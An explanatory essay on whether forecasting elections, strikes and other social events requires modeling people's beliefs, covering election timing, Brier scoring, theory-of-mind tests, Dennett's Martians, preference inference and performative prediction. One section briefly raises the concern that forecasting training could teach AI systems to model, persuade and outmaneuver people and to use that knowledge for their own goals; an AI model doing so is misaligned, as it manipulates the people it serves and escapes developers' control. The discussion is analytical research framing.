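# Does forecasting social and political events require modeling human beliefs and reactions?

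## The argument and the terms it uses

Forecasting a social or political event means assigning a probability to something people might do, such as electing a party, selling off a currency, signing a ceasefire or repealing a tax. Some methods predict the outcome directly from past data. For example, a model might predict a government's vote share using only economic growth and the leader's approval rating. Other methods first work out what the people involved believe and want, then predict their actions from that. Researchers in political science, economics and psychology have long asked how much this extra step improves forecasts. The question now matters to AI research as well, because developers train language models to forecast real events. If a model could only get better at forecasting what people do by learning how they think, training it to forecast would also teach it how people think.

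### An election in December

According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, Britain's next general election can come as late as 15 August 2029, but the prime minister can call one earlier. In the autumn of 2026 there was much speculation in Westminster about whether Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister that summer, would do so. On 25 October the radio presenter Iain Dale argued that he might, in *10 Reasons Why Andy Burnham May Call a 10 December General Election* (Dale, 2026), though he admitted to being more or less alone in thinking so. The forecasting question is whether Britain will hold a general election by 10 December 2026.

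Nearly all of Dale's reasons concern the state of Burnham's rivals, the mood of voters, or what Burnham makes of both. Reform UK, the populist party led by Nigel Farage, had lost a third of its support in a year. The Conservatives had few candidates in place and little money. Burnham had also sat in Gordon Brown's cabinet in 2007, when Brown backed away from an early election, and Dale thinks the memory still affects him. But *Burnham rules out early general election amid polling lead for Labour* (Lynch, Meakin-Durrant and Lithgow, 2026) reported Burnham saying in September that the next general election would be in 2029. Dale gives this denial no weight because, he says, every prime minister denies planning an early election until the day they announce it.

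The case against an early election also depended on beliefs. Dale read an eight-point Labour poll lead as a majority of about 50 seats. A month earlier, *Is Burnham right to rule out an early election?* (Dunn, 2026) had cited polling by the firm More in Common that projected 250 Labour seats out of 650 and a hung parliament. For forecasting the announcement, which estimate Burnham believed mattered more than which was right. *Will Andy Burnham Call an Early Election?* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg report in which a senior Labour official privately described an early election as madness.

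Smith (2003), in *Election Timing in Majoritarian Parliaments*, assumes that leaders know more than voters about how the coming year will go. A leader who expects good results can wait, but one who expects trouble has a reason to call an election early, while the polls are still favorable. Voters who understand this treat an early election as a sign of trouble and become less likely to support the government, so a prime minister has to predict what voters will infer from the timing. Smith's British cases fit this account. Gallup had Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives at 49 percent in May 1983, before she announced an election, and in June they took 42.2 percent of the vote, though they still won easily against a divided opposition. Harold Wilson lost the snap election he called in 1970, just after Labour overtook the Conservatives in the polls.

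Schleiter and Tavits (2016) reached a result more favorable to governments. They studied 318 parliamentary elections in 27 European countries and estimated that opportunistic timing gained the incumbent as much as five points of vote share. The two findings can both be true, because Smith compares the election result with the polls just before the announcement, and a government may lose part of its lead and still do better than if it had waited. A forecaster can also use the five-point estimate without any theory of what voters infer from an early call.

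A forecaster could ignore psychology and use only the *base rate*, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The Conversation's *Why the UK shouldn’t expect a general election* (2026) counts ten people before Burnham who became prime minister in the middle of a parliament since the Second World War. Only Anthony Eden, in 1955, immediately called an election and won it, so the base rate is one in ten. That figure depends on how Boris Johnson is classified. The article puts him among those who waited, but he took office in July 2019 and held an election that December, which is roughly the timetable Dale had in mind for Burnham. Counting Johnson would double the base rate to two in ten.

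Either figure gives a *reduced-form forecast*, one that predicts the outcome from past data without representing anyone's beliefs. The forecast may still depend on psychology, because somebody had to choose mid-term successors as the right class of cases, and that choice probably draws on some idea of why prime ministers call elections.

### The argument in four steps

The December question makes it tempting to think that forecasting people and understanding them are the same job. Spelled out, the argument for that view goes like this:

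1. Elections, wars, market moves and policies result from people's choices.
2. People choose according to what they believe, including what they believe about other people's beliefs and plans.
3. An accurate forecast of such events must therefore track those beliefs.
4. Training a system to forecast such events accurately therefore trains it in theory of mind (inferring what others believe, want and intend, and using that to understand or predict what they do) and in *opponent modeling* (predicting a particular adversary's moves in order to choose one's own moves against them).

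Few people would dispute the first two steps, though luck, law and money also shape events, and knowing about them can often help a forecaster. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues describe a question about whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by September 2011. According to headlines, a majority of members favored recognition. A forecaster who knew UN procedure would also have known how many ways the permanent members of the Security Council had to delay a vote. This advantage comes mostly from knowing the rules, although a delay still depends on someone wanting it.

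The weak word in step 3 is "track." A statistician who relates early elections to poll leads will pick up some of the effect of prime ministers' confidence, because confident prime ministers tend to be ahead in the polls. The calculation tracks their confidence without including it as a variable, and that may be enough as long as leaders keep responding to polls as they did before. If leaders learned to distrust poll leads (Theresa May had one in 2017 and lost her majority), the old relation could fail, and a forecaster who had thought about why it held would have some warning.

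Step 4 makes two jumps. It assumes that a system learns whatever would be useful to it, but training only rewards lower error, however the system achieves it. It also moves from predicting people to acting against them. Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch's guess about Burnham was opponent modeling in the proper sense because she had to decide how fast to pick candidates in case he surprised her, whereas a forecaster of the December election has no such decision to make.

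### Three things "requires" could mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "requires," which can carry claims of very different strength.

The strongest claim is that forecasting human events without modeling beliefs is impossible in principle, whatever the data and computing power. A single coherent description of a forecaster who does this would refute the claim, so a thought experiment could be enough. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined Martians who predict people without attributing beliefs to them. Published forecasts raise a separate theoretical problem. People may read a forecast and change what they do, so the publisher seems to need some account of that reaction.

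A more modest claim is that leaving beliefs out makes forecasts less accurate in practice, given the data and methods forecasters have. The size of the loss can vary with the event, so the claim could be true of ceasefire talks but not of a routine election. Testing it requires comparing forecasts of the same events from methods that model beliefs and methods that don't. The evidence comes from elections, markets, court rulings, economic policy, and wars and negotiations.

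There is reason to doubt that understanding other people is enough to forecast political events well. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked professionals to forecast such events up to five years ahead, and, as Mellers and colleagues recount, they often struggled to beat simple statistical rules. Those experts presumably understood other people about as well as anyone does. In the later tournament that Mellers and colleagues analyzed, 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria on a given date. Scores on tests of pattern reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy to some degree, as did training in probabilistic reasoning, where people learned to look for comparable past cases and take the "outside" view. None of the tests measured how well a person infers what others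 believe, so the results don't show whether that skill would have helped.

The third claim is that a system rewarded for accurate forecasts will come to model minds. It is independent of the other two claims, since a network might learn to represent beliefs even if a method requiring less computation would have worked, or rely on shortcuts even if modeling beliefs would have worked better. Only studies of trained systems can show whether the claim is true. The relevant studies cover AI forecasters, neural networks that learn to predict behavior, and programs that play games such as poker and Diplomacy against people.

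### Theory of mind and the missing marble

Psychologists usually introduce theory of mind with a story from a 1985 study by Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Children are then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble was moved, but young children tend to say the box. To answer correctly, a child has to distinguish what Sally believes from what is true and base the prediction on her belief. This is a *false-belief test*. The belief has to be false because a child could otherwise give the right answer by pointing to the marble.

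Like Sally, Harold Wilson acted on a false belief in 1970. He called an election because he expected Labour to win, and it lost. A forecaster who knew that Labour would lose, and who reasoned only from that fact, would have predicted that Wilson would not call the election. A method can be said to contain a *belief model* if it gets such cases right by representing what particular people believe and deriving their actions from those beliefs.

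Passing the test does not show how the test-taker reached the answers. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation, two questions that researchers often conflate. They compare this to a machine that multiplies by looking up every product in a table. It gives the same answers as a machine that calculates them, but we would not say it had learned how to multiply.

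They think this confusion explains much of the disagreement over older language models. In one study GPT-4, released in 2023, solved 75 percent of a set of false-belief tasks, about the level of six-year-olds. Other researchers found that small changes to such stories, which would hardly trouble a person, caused the models to make mistakes. The first study measured whether the answers were correct, while the other researchers were trying to learn how the models computed them. Forecasting accuracy is also a measure of answers. A good record shows that the probabilities were good, but showing that a belief model produced them requires another kind of evidence.

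### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*. The forecast f is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score for one question is (f − o)², and a forecaster's overall score is the average over questions. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave the December election a 10 percent chance would score (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it did not happen, and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it did. Some researchers, including Mellers and colleagues, add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no," which doubles every score. A 75 percent forecast of something that happens scores 0.125 on their scale and 0.0625 on the one used here.

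The rule rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is p, a forecast of f has an expected score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when f equals p, so shading a forecast up or down from p worsens the expected score.

The ten earlier mid-term prime ministers show what a base rate can do under this rule. Take the narrow count, in which only Eden went to the polls at once:

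| Forecast for each of the ten | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50 percent every time | 0.25 |
| 10 percent every time (the base rate) | 0.09 |
| 60 percent for Eden, 5 percent for the rest | 0.018 |

The bottom row is invented to represent a forecaster with real insight into Eden. The 10 percent row also benefits from hindsight. Most of the improvement over a coin flip comes from the base rate alone, and insight into a particular leader can improve the score by at most another 0.09. When events are rare, a method that ignores beliefs can therefore look nearly as good as one that models them, even if it misses the only case people cared about.

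*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. Events given a 70 percent chance, for example, should occur about 70 percent of the time. The forecaster who says 10 percent every time is perfectly calibrated over these ten cases but has not distinguished Eden from any of the others. Good calibration is useful, but it is weak evidence of insight into people.

### Why the answer matters for AI

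Some people who work on AI want to use it to improve public judgment, and forecasting is one of their priorities. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, favors advancing AI's ability to understand and predict the world ahead of its ability to build new technology. The author suspects, but is not confident, that this order is safer, because new technologies bring accidents and misuse that better foresight might help avoid. One proposal is to have AI generate and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions that could serve as training data.

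The same essay raises the concern that AI systems could use what they know for their own goals more effectively than developers can use it for theirs. The four-step argument bears on this concern. If practice at forecasting elections and wars also teaches a system to model voters and generals, then the supposedly safer kind of progress also produces a skill useful for persuading and outmaneuvering people, and some researchers would prefer that AI systems not model humans at all. If the argument fails at its last step, developers could have the better forecasts without that side effect. The concern therefore depends on what training produces, and hardly at all on whether a Martian could make the same forecasts without attributing beliefs to people.

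## Dennett's Martians: predicting people without attributing beliefs to them

Dennett (1981) took the Martians in *True Believers* from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who had used them to object to Dennett's theory of what it is to have a belief.

The theory starts from three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, the predictor works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, the predictor assumes that it will do what its makers designed it to do. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, the predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to pursue those wants based on those beliefs.

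Dennett starts by assuming that people believe every truth that matters to them and that their experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation of its origin, such as the misleading polls behind Harold Wilson's in 1970. The method rarely picks out one exact action. It can't predict which shares a trader will buy this afternoon, though it may justify confidence that the trader won't buy utilities. In chess, it typically narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

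According to Dennett, having beliefs just means being a system whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity. Nozick objected by imagining Martians so intelligent that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They see Wall Street as clouds of particles rather than brokers and bids, and can calculate the Dow Jones closing figure days ahead. They never attribute beliefs to anyone, and if they don't need to, then whether people have beliefs seems to depend on who is watching.

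### What the Martians would miss

Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. But he could have dialed with another finger or used other words, or a colleague could have made the call, and the market would have behaved the same way. All these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares. A Martian who doesn't see this has missed a regularity that could also be used to make predictions.

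This probably wouldn't make the Martians' forecasts any less accurate. If they can calculate what will happen, they can presumably also calculate what would have happened had the broker used his other hand. By running many such variations, they would find that the order goes through each time, though they would lack a short way to describe the regularity.

Dennett's other example shows the advantage of the short description. A Martian and an Earthling both watch Mrs. Gardner answer the phone in her kitchen. She learns that her husband is on his way home with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. From hearing only her side of the call, the Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating many physical details, including how the car will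 brake to avoid a collision at an intersection five miles away. Human forecasters are in the Earthling's position, so the Martian's method is little help to them.

Dennett admits that the contest is flawed because a Martian who bets against an Earthling already treats the Earthling as someone who believes things and wants to win. He concludes that intelligent beings can't avoid taking the intentional stance toward themselves and those they communicate with. That seems right, but a Martian who only watches Wall Street has no opponent to treat this way.

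Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explained more exactly what it means for such a regularity to be real. Sending a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if each dot is sent separately. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray spots, the sender can use a shorter message that gives the rule for the bars and lists the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, even if no one has found that description.

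Dennett's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer and so play chess. Anyone who applied the rule cell by cell would predict this chess player perfectly, but would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realized it was playing chess could just look for White's best move. That prediction would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might break the machine. Dennett accepts that predicting from physics is more accurate than using the intentional stance, but it usually requires more computation than anyone could carry out.

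Other philosophers thought Dennett had made beliefs either too real or not real enough. Jerry Fodor held that the pattern in people's behavior is real only if matching structures in their brains produce it. Dennett answered that behavior can be orderly without that order being written down in the brain, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing them. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a better pattern and make talk of beliefs obsolete. Dennett agreed that a complete neural description would predict more, but doubted it would be usable. None of the three disputed that attributing beliefs is a good way to predict people.

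### Summing out beliefs

The Martians rely on physics that nobody can do, but ordinary statistics can also do without beliefs. Let *history* stand for everything a forecaster could observe up to now, and let *b* range over the things a person might believe. Then

P(action | history) = Σ_b P(action | b) × P(b | history)

The right side is a belief model. It combines how likely each belief is, given the history, with how likely the action is, given that belief. (This assumes that the history affects the action only through the belief. If it doesn't, the probability of the action has to be conditioned on the history as well as the belief, and the argument is the same.) The left side doesn't contain beliefs, because adding over all of them removes them. A forecaster with enough past cases can get the same number by counting how often the action followed that history.

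The formula also covers false beliefs. Someone who had often watched people return to a room after their things had been moved would bet that Sally will look in the basket, without needing an opinion about what she thinks.

Suppose a union leader calls a strike with probability 0.8 if she believes her firm can afford a raise and 0.1 if she believes it can't. After a good profit report, there is a 0.9 probability that she believes it can, so the probability of a strike is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A forecaster who had never heard of her would also arrive at 73 percent from a long table of reports and strikes.

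Then the firm's accounts turn out to be unreliable. A good report now convinces the leader only half the time, so the chance of a strike falls to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45, but the forecaster's table still gives 0.73. Using the outdated figure raises the expected Brier score by the square of its error, 0.28², or about 0.078.

| After a good report | While the leader trusts reports | After the accounts are discredited |
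|---|---|---|
| True chance of a strike | 73% | 45% |
| Forecast from the table | 73% | 73% |
| Expected Brier score, table | 0.197 | 0.326 |
| Expected Brier score, belief model with the right numbers | 0.197 | 0.248 |

As long as the leader trusts the reports, modeling her beliefs does not improve the forecasts. Once she stops trusting them, the table's forecasts are worse than guessing 50 percent every time, which scores 0.25. Economists call the policy version of this problem the Lucas critique.

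The belief model's advantage depends on someone judging how far her trust has fallen. Any estimate between 0.1 and 0.9 beats the table. But a forecaster who decided she would now dismiss every good report would predict a 10 percent chance of a strike and expect to score 0.370, which is worse than using the old figure. The model also works here because only one of its numbers changed. If the scandal had made the leader angrier and more willing to strike, the forecaster would have had to revise the 0.8 as well.

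A forecaster who ignores beliefs could instead start a new table. On average, the new count would predict better than the old one after only four more good reports. That is quick if reports come monthly, but it doesn't help to forecast what happens after the next one. Adding a column for whether the accounts are discredited doesn't help either, because there are no past cases to put in it. The formula still holds for the fuller history, but nobody can count the number on the left. The Martians avoid this difficulty because they calculate from physical laws, which an accounting scandal doesn't change.

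With one report and one decision, the belief model is also the longer description, because it uses three numbers and the table uses one. But suppose any of ten sources might tell the leader whether the firm can pay, and ten of her decisions depend on the answer. A table pairing each source with each decision has 100 entries. The belief model needs only 30 numbers: ten for how far each source convinces her, and twenty for how she makes each decision when she is convinced and when she isn't. If she stops trusting one source, one number changes in the belief model and ten change in the table. A pattern is real in Dennett's sense when it allows a shorter description, as the belief model does here.

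### Why behavior alone doesn't reveal what people think

Even a forecaster with an excellent record can't work backward from it to what people believe and want without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which concerns AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them. Behavior alone isn't enough because people don't always act in their own interests. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose.

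They describe a person using two parts. A *reward function* R gives the value she places on each action in each situation. A *planner* p, which contains all her reasoning and biases, turns those values into behavior. The pair fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is what she would do in every situation. They assume the observer already knows π and so can predict everything she does.

Even this observer can't tell what she wants, because any reward function fits her behavior if combined with a suitable planner. She might value exactly the actions she takes and be perfectly rational, or she might hate those actions and always choose what she wants least. She might also want nothing, and have a planner that would produce the same behavior whatever she wanted.

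Choosing the simplest explanation would not single out a person's real wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the person is enough to generate her behavior, so none can be much simpler than the behavior itself. The three absurd pairs are barely more complex than the behavior, so they are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that sensible pairs are more complex because they must also record her biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number sways what she will pay for chocolate compared with wine. Reversing both her wants and her planner adds only a few characters to the program, so her real wants and their exact opposites are about equally simple. The whole result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

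They conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to reason. People apparently share many of these assumptions, which would explain why they often agree about one another's motives.

The result is about wants, but it also applies to beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs among the human limitations that a planner has to represent, so if behavior doesn't determine the planner, it doesn't determine the beliefs either. In the strike example, a contrarian leader might strike with probability 0.8 when she believes the firm can't pay, and 0.1 when she believes it can. She takes good reports as a sign of fraud, so only 10 percent of them lead her to believe the firm can pay. She too strikes after 73 percent of good reports.

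The two leaders might react differently to an outside audit. If both believed its finding that the firm could pay, the original leader would strike 80 percent of the time and the contrarian 10 percent. But the contrarian might think the audit was fraudulent too, and then the two would again behave the same way. Asking her what she thinks doesn't settle what she believes, because her answer is also behavior, and someone has to decide whether to believe it, as Iain Dale did with Andy Burnham's denials.

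The assumption that people mostly believe what good evidence shows them rules out the contrarian. This assumption is close to Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs. It probably makes beliefs easier to infer than wants, because an observer can often find out what evidence someone has seen but has no similar way to check what that person ought to want.

In 1981 Dennett thought that radically different interpretations of a person were possible in theory but hardly mattered in practice. He compared human behavior to a very long coded message, which rarely has two unrelated solutions. By 1991 he took the possibility more seriously. He imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs to a woman called Ella. They sometimes make different predictions, but they are right about equally often, and both explain their errors as noise. Dennett argued that there might be no further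 fact about which of them had described her real beliefs. Similarly, two forecasters with identical Brier scores could attribute different beliefs to the same people, with no further fact about which of them was right.

### Behavior rules or belief attribution?

Psychologists who study apes have argued for decades over a practical version of this problem. In one experiment, Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello hid food in one of two cups between a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one. The subordinate was less likely to go for the food if the dominant had also watched the experimenter hide it, so it seemed to understand what its rival knew.

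Povinelli and Vonk (2003) disagreed in *Chimpanzee minds*, arguing that the subordinate could be following a rule, such as leaving food alone if a dominant animal has faced it. To work out that a rival has seen the food, a chimpanzee must first notice which way the rival was facing, and that is all it needs to apply the rule. Better controls don't help, because any cue that reveals the rival's knowledge can also go into a rule. They suggested that humans and chimpanzees both sort behavior into categories and use those to predict it, but that only humans also evolved a habit of explaining behavior by mental states. If so, people would see mind-reading in chimpanzees whether or not chimpanzees were capable of it.

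In *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* (2005), Andrews replied that this argument would also defeat the evidence from children. A four-year-old who expects Sally to look in the basket might just be using the rule that people look for things where they left them. Her point is that no single test of prediction can show that anyone has a theory of mind, not that children lack one. Researchers should therefore judge by all the evidence together.

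Andrews also thinks people attribute beliefs less often than philosophers suppose. A guest who hears that her hosts are pious can predict a prayer before dinner, even if she has never eaten with a religious family. People also predict from the situation, or assume that others will do what they would do themselves. These shortcuts can mislead, since people tend to overestimate how much others resemble them. Andrews thinks people attribute beliefs mainly to explain behavior that surprised them, and the explanation may then improve later predictions. The strike forecaster would be doing this if he saw a good report pass without a strike, asked why, and learned about the accounts.

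To separate the two explanations, Povinelli and Vonk proposed a test with two buckets. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket over her head and can see nothing, then puts on a blue one and finds that she can see through it. Later she meets people wearing the buckets, which she has never seen anyone else do, and can beg from one of them for food. If she chooses the person in the blue bucket, she has presumably worked out who can see her. Andrews objected that the chimpanzee might have learned only that it is hard to do things in a red bucket. She could then predict that others would have the same trouble without thinking about their minds, just as someone who gets sick from a berry can predict that it will make others sick.

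Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), tried a version of the test on 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Some apes learned that a cloth barrier was opaque, and others that it was see-through. All then watched the same video, in which an actor saw another character hide an object in a box and then went behind a barrier of that kind. While he was there, the other character moved the object to a second box and then took it away. When the actor came back and reached toward the boxes, the apes who had learned that the barrier was opaque looked longer at the box where he had last seen the object, while the others showed no such preference.

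The evidence is suggestive but limited. Only 30 of the apes looked at either box while the actor was reaching, and the two groups didn't differ in where they looked first. Kano and colleagues also concede that the apes could still have been following a rule that people search wherever they last had a clear line of sight to an object. The apes might have learned from experience whether the barrier blocks that line of sight.

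By this point the rule does much of what a belief model does, because it tracks what a particular individual has seen and keeps that record fixed when the world changes. Some psychologists take a middle position, that apes and infants record where someone last encountered an object without representing a belief as such. That record would be enough to predict where Sally will look for her marble, but not what someone will do when they are mistaken about an object's identity.

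In a 2025 study, bonobos pointed to hidden food more often when their human partner hadn't seen where it was. Tauzin (2025) replied in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* that the bonobos had learned from earlier trials that they would be fed without pointing if the partner had seen the food being hidden.

For forecasting, the difference matters most in new situations. According to Call (2001), an animal that relies on particular cues has to learn each new problem afresh, while one that has grasped the general relationship can apply it to new cases. Similarly, the table and the belief model give the same strike forecasts until the accounts are discredited, so we can only tell them apart by forecasts made after such a change.

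### Is it impossible in principle?

It is possible in principle to forecast human events without modeling beliefs. Dennett's Martians are a coherent example of forecasters who do this using physics. Someone who knew how often each action follows each complete history could also do it without any physics, by using the summing-out formula.

The Martians' calculation includes every particle in the broker's brain, so it includes whatever physical states make up his belief that General Motors is a good buy. A defender of the claim could call this modeling his beliefs, but that would make the claim trivial, because the Martians model his digestion in the same sense. They also still couldn't say what he believed, which a model of his beliefs would have to let them do.

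If the Martians could calculate the effects of their own phone calls, they could still manipulate the broker without attributing beliefs to him, by searching for a call that would make him sell.

The LessWrong essay *grokking the intentional stance* argues that a model meant to work in new situations should mirror the real causes of behavior as closely as possible. Those causes can be described as beliefs, neural activity or the motion of particles. Human forecasters can't calculate how the particles move and know too little about the neurons, so beliefs are often their only practical choice. An AI system trained on enough data might find some other description, or it might learn to represent people's beliefs. Researchers can investigate which it has done by looking inside the system.

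Dennett's Martians also have an advantage over most published forecasters, because the people whose behavior they predict don't see the predictions. If the broker learned that the Martians expected him to buy General Motors, he might buy something else.

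## Published forecasts that change the outcome they predict

People who read a forecast about themselves can act on it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics. He thought any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did, and so change the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, 2023).

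Morgenstern illustrated the problem with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is fleeing Professor Moriarty on a train to Dover that stops only at Canterbury, and Moriarty is following on a faster train. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work this out and stop at Canterbury too, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. Any forecast of where Holmes will get off becomes wrong once he reads it.

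Forecasts can also cause what they predict. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because depositors believe a rumor that it is about to fail and withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A *reflexive forecast* is one that raises or lowers the chance of what it predicts once people learn of it.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

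Two papers published in 1954 answered Morgenstern. In one, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may. Morgenstern's problem applies only to public predictions, so the question was whether a public prediction could change what people did and still come true.

The other paper, by Herbert Simon, was about elections. Some voters may switch to the candidate they expect to win (the *bandwagon effect*), and others to the one they expect to lose (the *underdog effect*). Suppose 49 percent of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast. There is a bandwagon effect, so each point by which the published forecast falls below 50 percent costs her half a point of support. If P is the published forecast and V is her actual support, then

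V = 0.49 + 0.5(P − 0.5) = 0.24 + 0.5P

If a forecaster publishes the private figure of 49 percent, the candidate will get 48.5 percent. The forecast is correct only if the published figure, P, equals the resulting vote share, V. Solving P = 0.24 + 0.5P gives 0.48, so 48 percent is the only forecast that comes true. Mathematicians call this value a *fixed point*. If voters favored the underdog just as strongly, the fixed point would be about 49.3 percent.

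Simon showed that, under quite general conditions, there is a forecast that will still be correct after voters react to it. A square graph can show the published forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both from 0 to 100 percent. The curve showing how voters react runs from the left edge to the right. If it has no breaks, it must touch or cross the diagonal line where the forecast equals the result.

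The argument depends on the result changing continuously with the forecast and staying within a bounded range. Support can't go above 100 percent, so it can't always be two points higher than the forecast, which would make every forecast wrong. Vote counts are whole numbers, so the result changes in steps rather than continuously, but with millions of voters the steps are too small to matter.

Grunberg and Modigliani proved the same thing for the price of a commodity. Suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect, which depends on the published forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that their model reduces to one equation, p = R(P), where P is the forecast price and p is the actual price. If R is continuous and bounded, at least one forecast would come true if published. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that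 the main difficulty in social forecasting is making a correct private prediction, and that publishing it adds little difficulty.

Palacio-Vera objects that there may be a correct forecast that no one can find. Solving the equation requires knowing R, which includes how much suppliers believe the forecaster. In the election example, suppose voters lose some trust in forecasts, so that each point the forecast falls below 50 now lowers the candidate's result by only 0.2 points. Publishing 48 percent would then produce 48.6. This 0.6-point error is small, but it would be larger if the forecast were further from 50. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist at all, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

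### When no single forecast comes true

Holmes's case violates the continuity condition. Suppose someone announces the probability that he will get off at Dover. If the announced probability is 50 percent or less, he goes to Dover, and if it is more, he gets off at Canterbury. The true probability is always 100 percent or zero, and it jumps from one to the other at 50 percent, where the curve would have crossed the diagonal. Thresholds like this are common. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) mentions school counselors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a cutoff.

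Perdomo shows that a forecaster can stay calibrated despite the jump by randomizing. If the forecaster flips a coin to decide whether to announce 50 or 51 percent, Holmes will go to Dover half the time, so the forecasts of about 50 percent, taken together, will be well calibrated. But they won't help Moriarty choose a station.

In Perdomo's own example, an event is one percentage point more likely than announced if the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher. Randomizing just around 50 percent again gives good calibration, with a Brier score of about 0.25. Announcing zero would make the true chance 1 percent and give a better score of 0.01. The usual proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. In this example it does, so the forecaster scores best by announcing a number that makes the event almost certain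 to happen or almost certain not to.

### Finding the forecast by trial and error

A forecaster can find the fixed point without knowing the formula for V or why voters react to the forecast. Suppose she publishes 40 percent, polls voters after they have seen the forecast, and finds support at 44. She publishes 44 and gets 46, then publishes 46 and gets 47. Each round halves the distance to the fixed point, 48 percent. She could also draw a straight line through the results of the first two rounds and solve for 48 directly.

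This procedure can fail if people react too strongly. With a steep underdog effect, such as V = 1.2 − 1.5P for forecasts near the middle, the fixed point is still 48 percent, but publishing 46 gives 51, publishing 51 gives 43.5, and each error is larger than the last. She can fix this by moving the forecast only a fifth of the way toward each new result, which takes it from 46 to 47 and then to 47.5.

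Machine learning has a similar problem when a model's predictions affect the data it will later learn from. As *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out, a bank's prediction that a client is a poor risk can raise the client's interest rate, which changes the client's finances. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues described this problem in general mathematical terms. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces. Such a model corresponds to the fixed point in Simon's election, and the usual way to look for one is to keep retraining the model on new data.

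They proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model under three conditions. The loss function, which measures the model's errors, must curve upward by at least γ everywhere as the model's settings change, and its gradient must change by at most β times any change in the data. The third condition limits how strongly people react. If changing the model by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, then ε must be less than γ/β. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the election example, measuring loss as half the squared error makes γ and β both 1, and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each round. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge.

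Perdomo's 2025 result removes the limit on how people react. It requires only that outcomes fall within a bounded range and that the forecaster sees the outcome after each announcement. His method produces a randomized forecast whose calibration error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes about four times as many.

### Do forecasters have to model the reaction?

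These results show that public forecasting is possible without modeling beliefs. A public forecaster may need to know how outcomes vary with what she publishes, but that relationship is reduced-form, meaning it doesn't specify the beliefs that produce it. With enough trials, she doesn't even need to work out that relationship explicitly.

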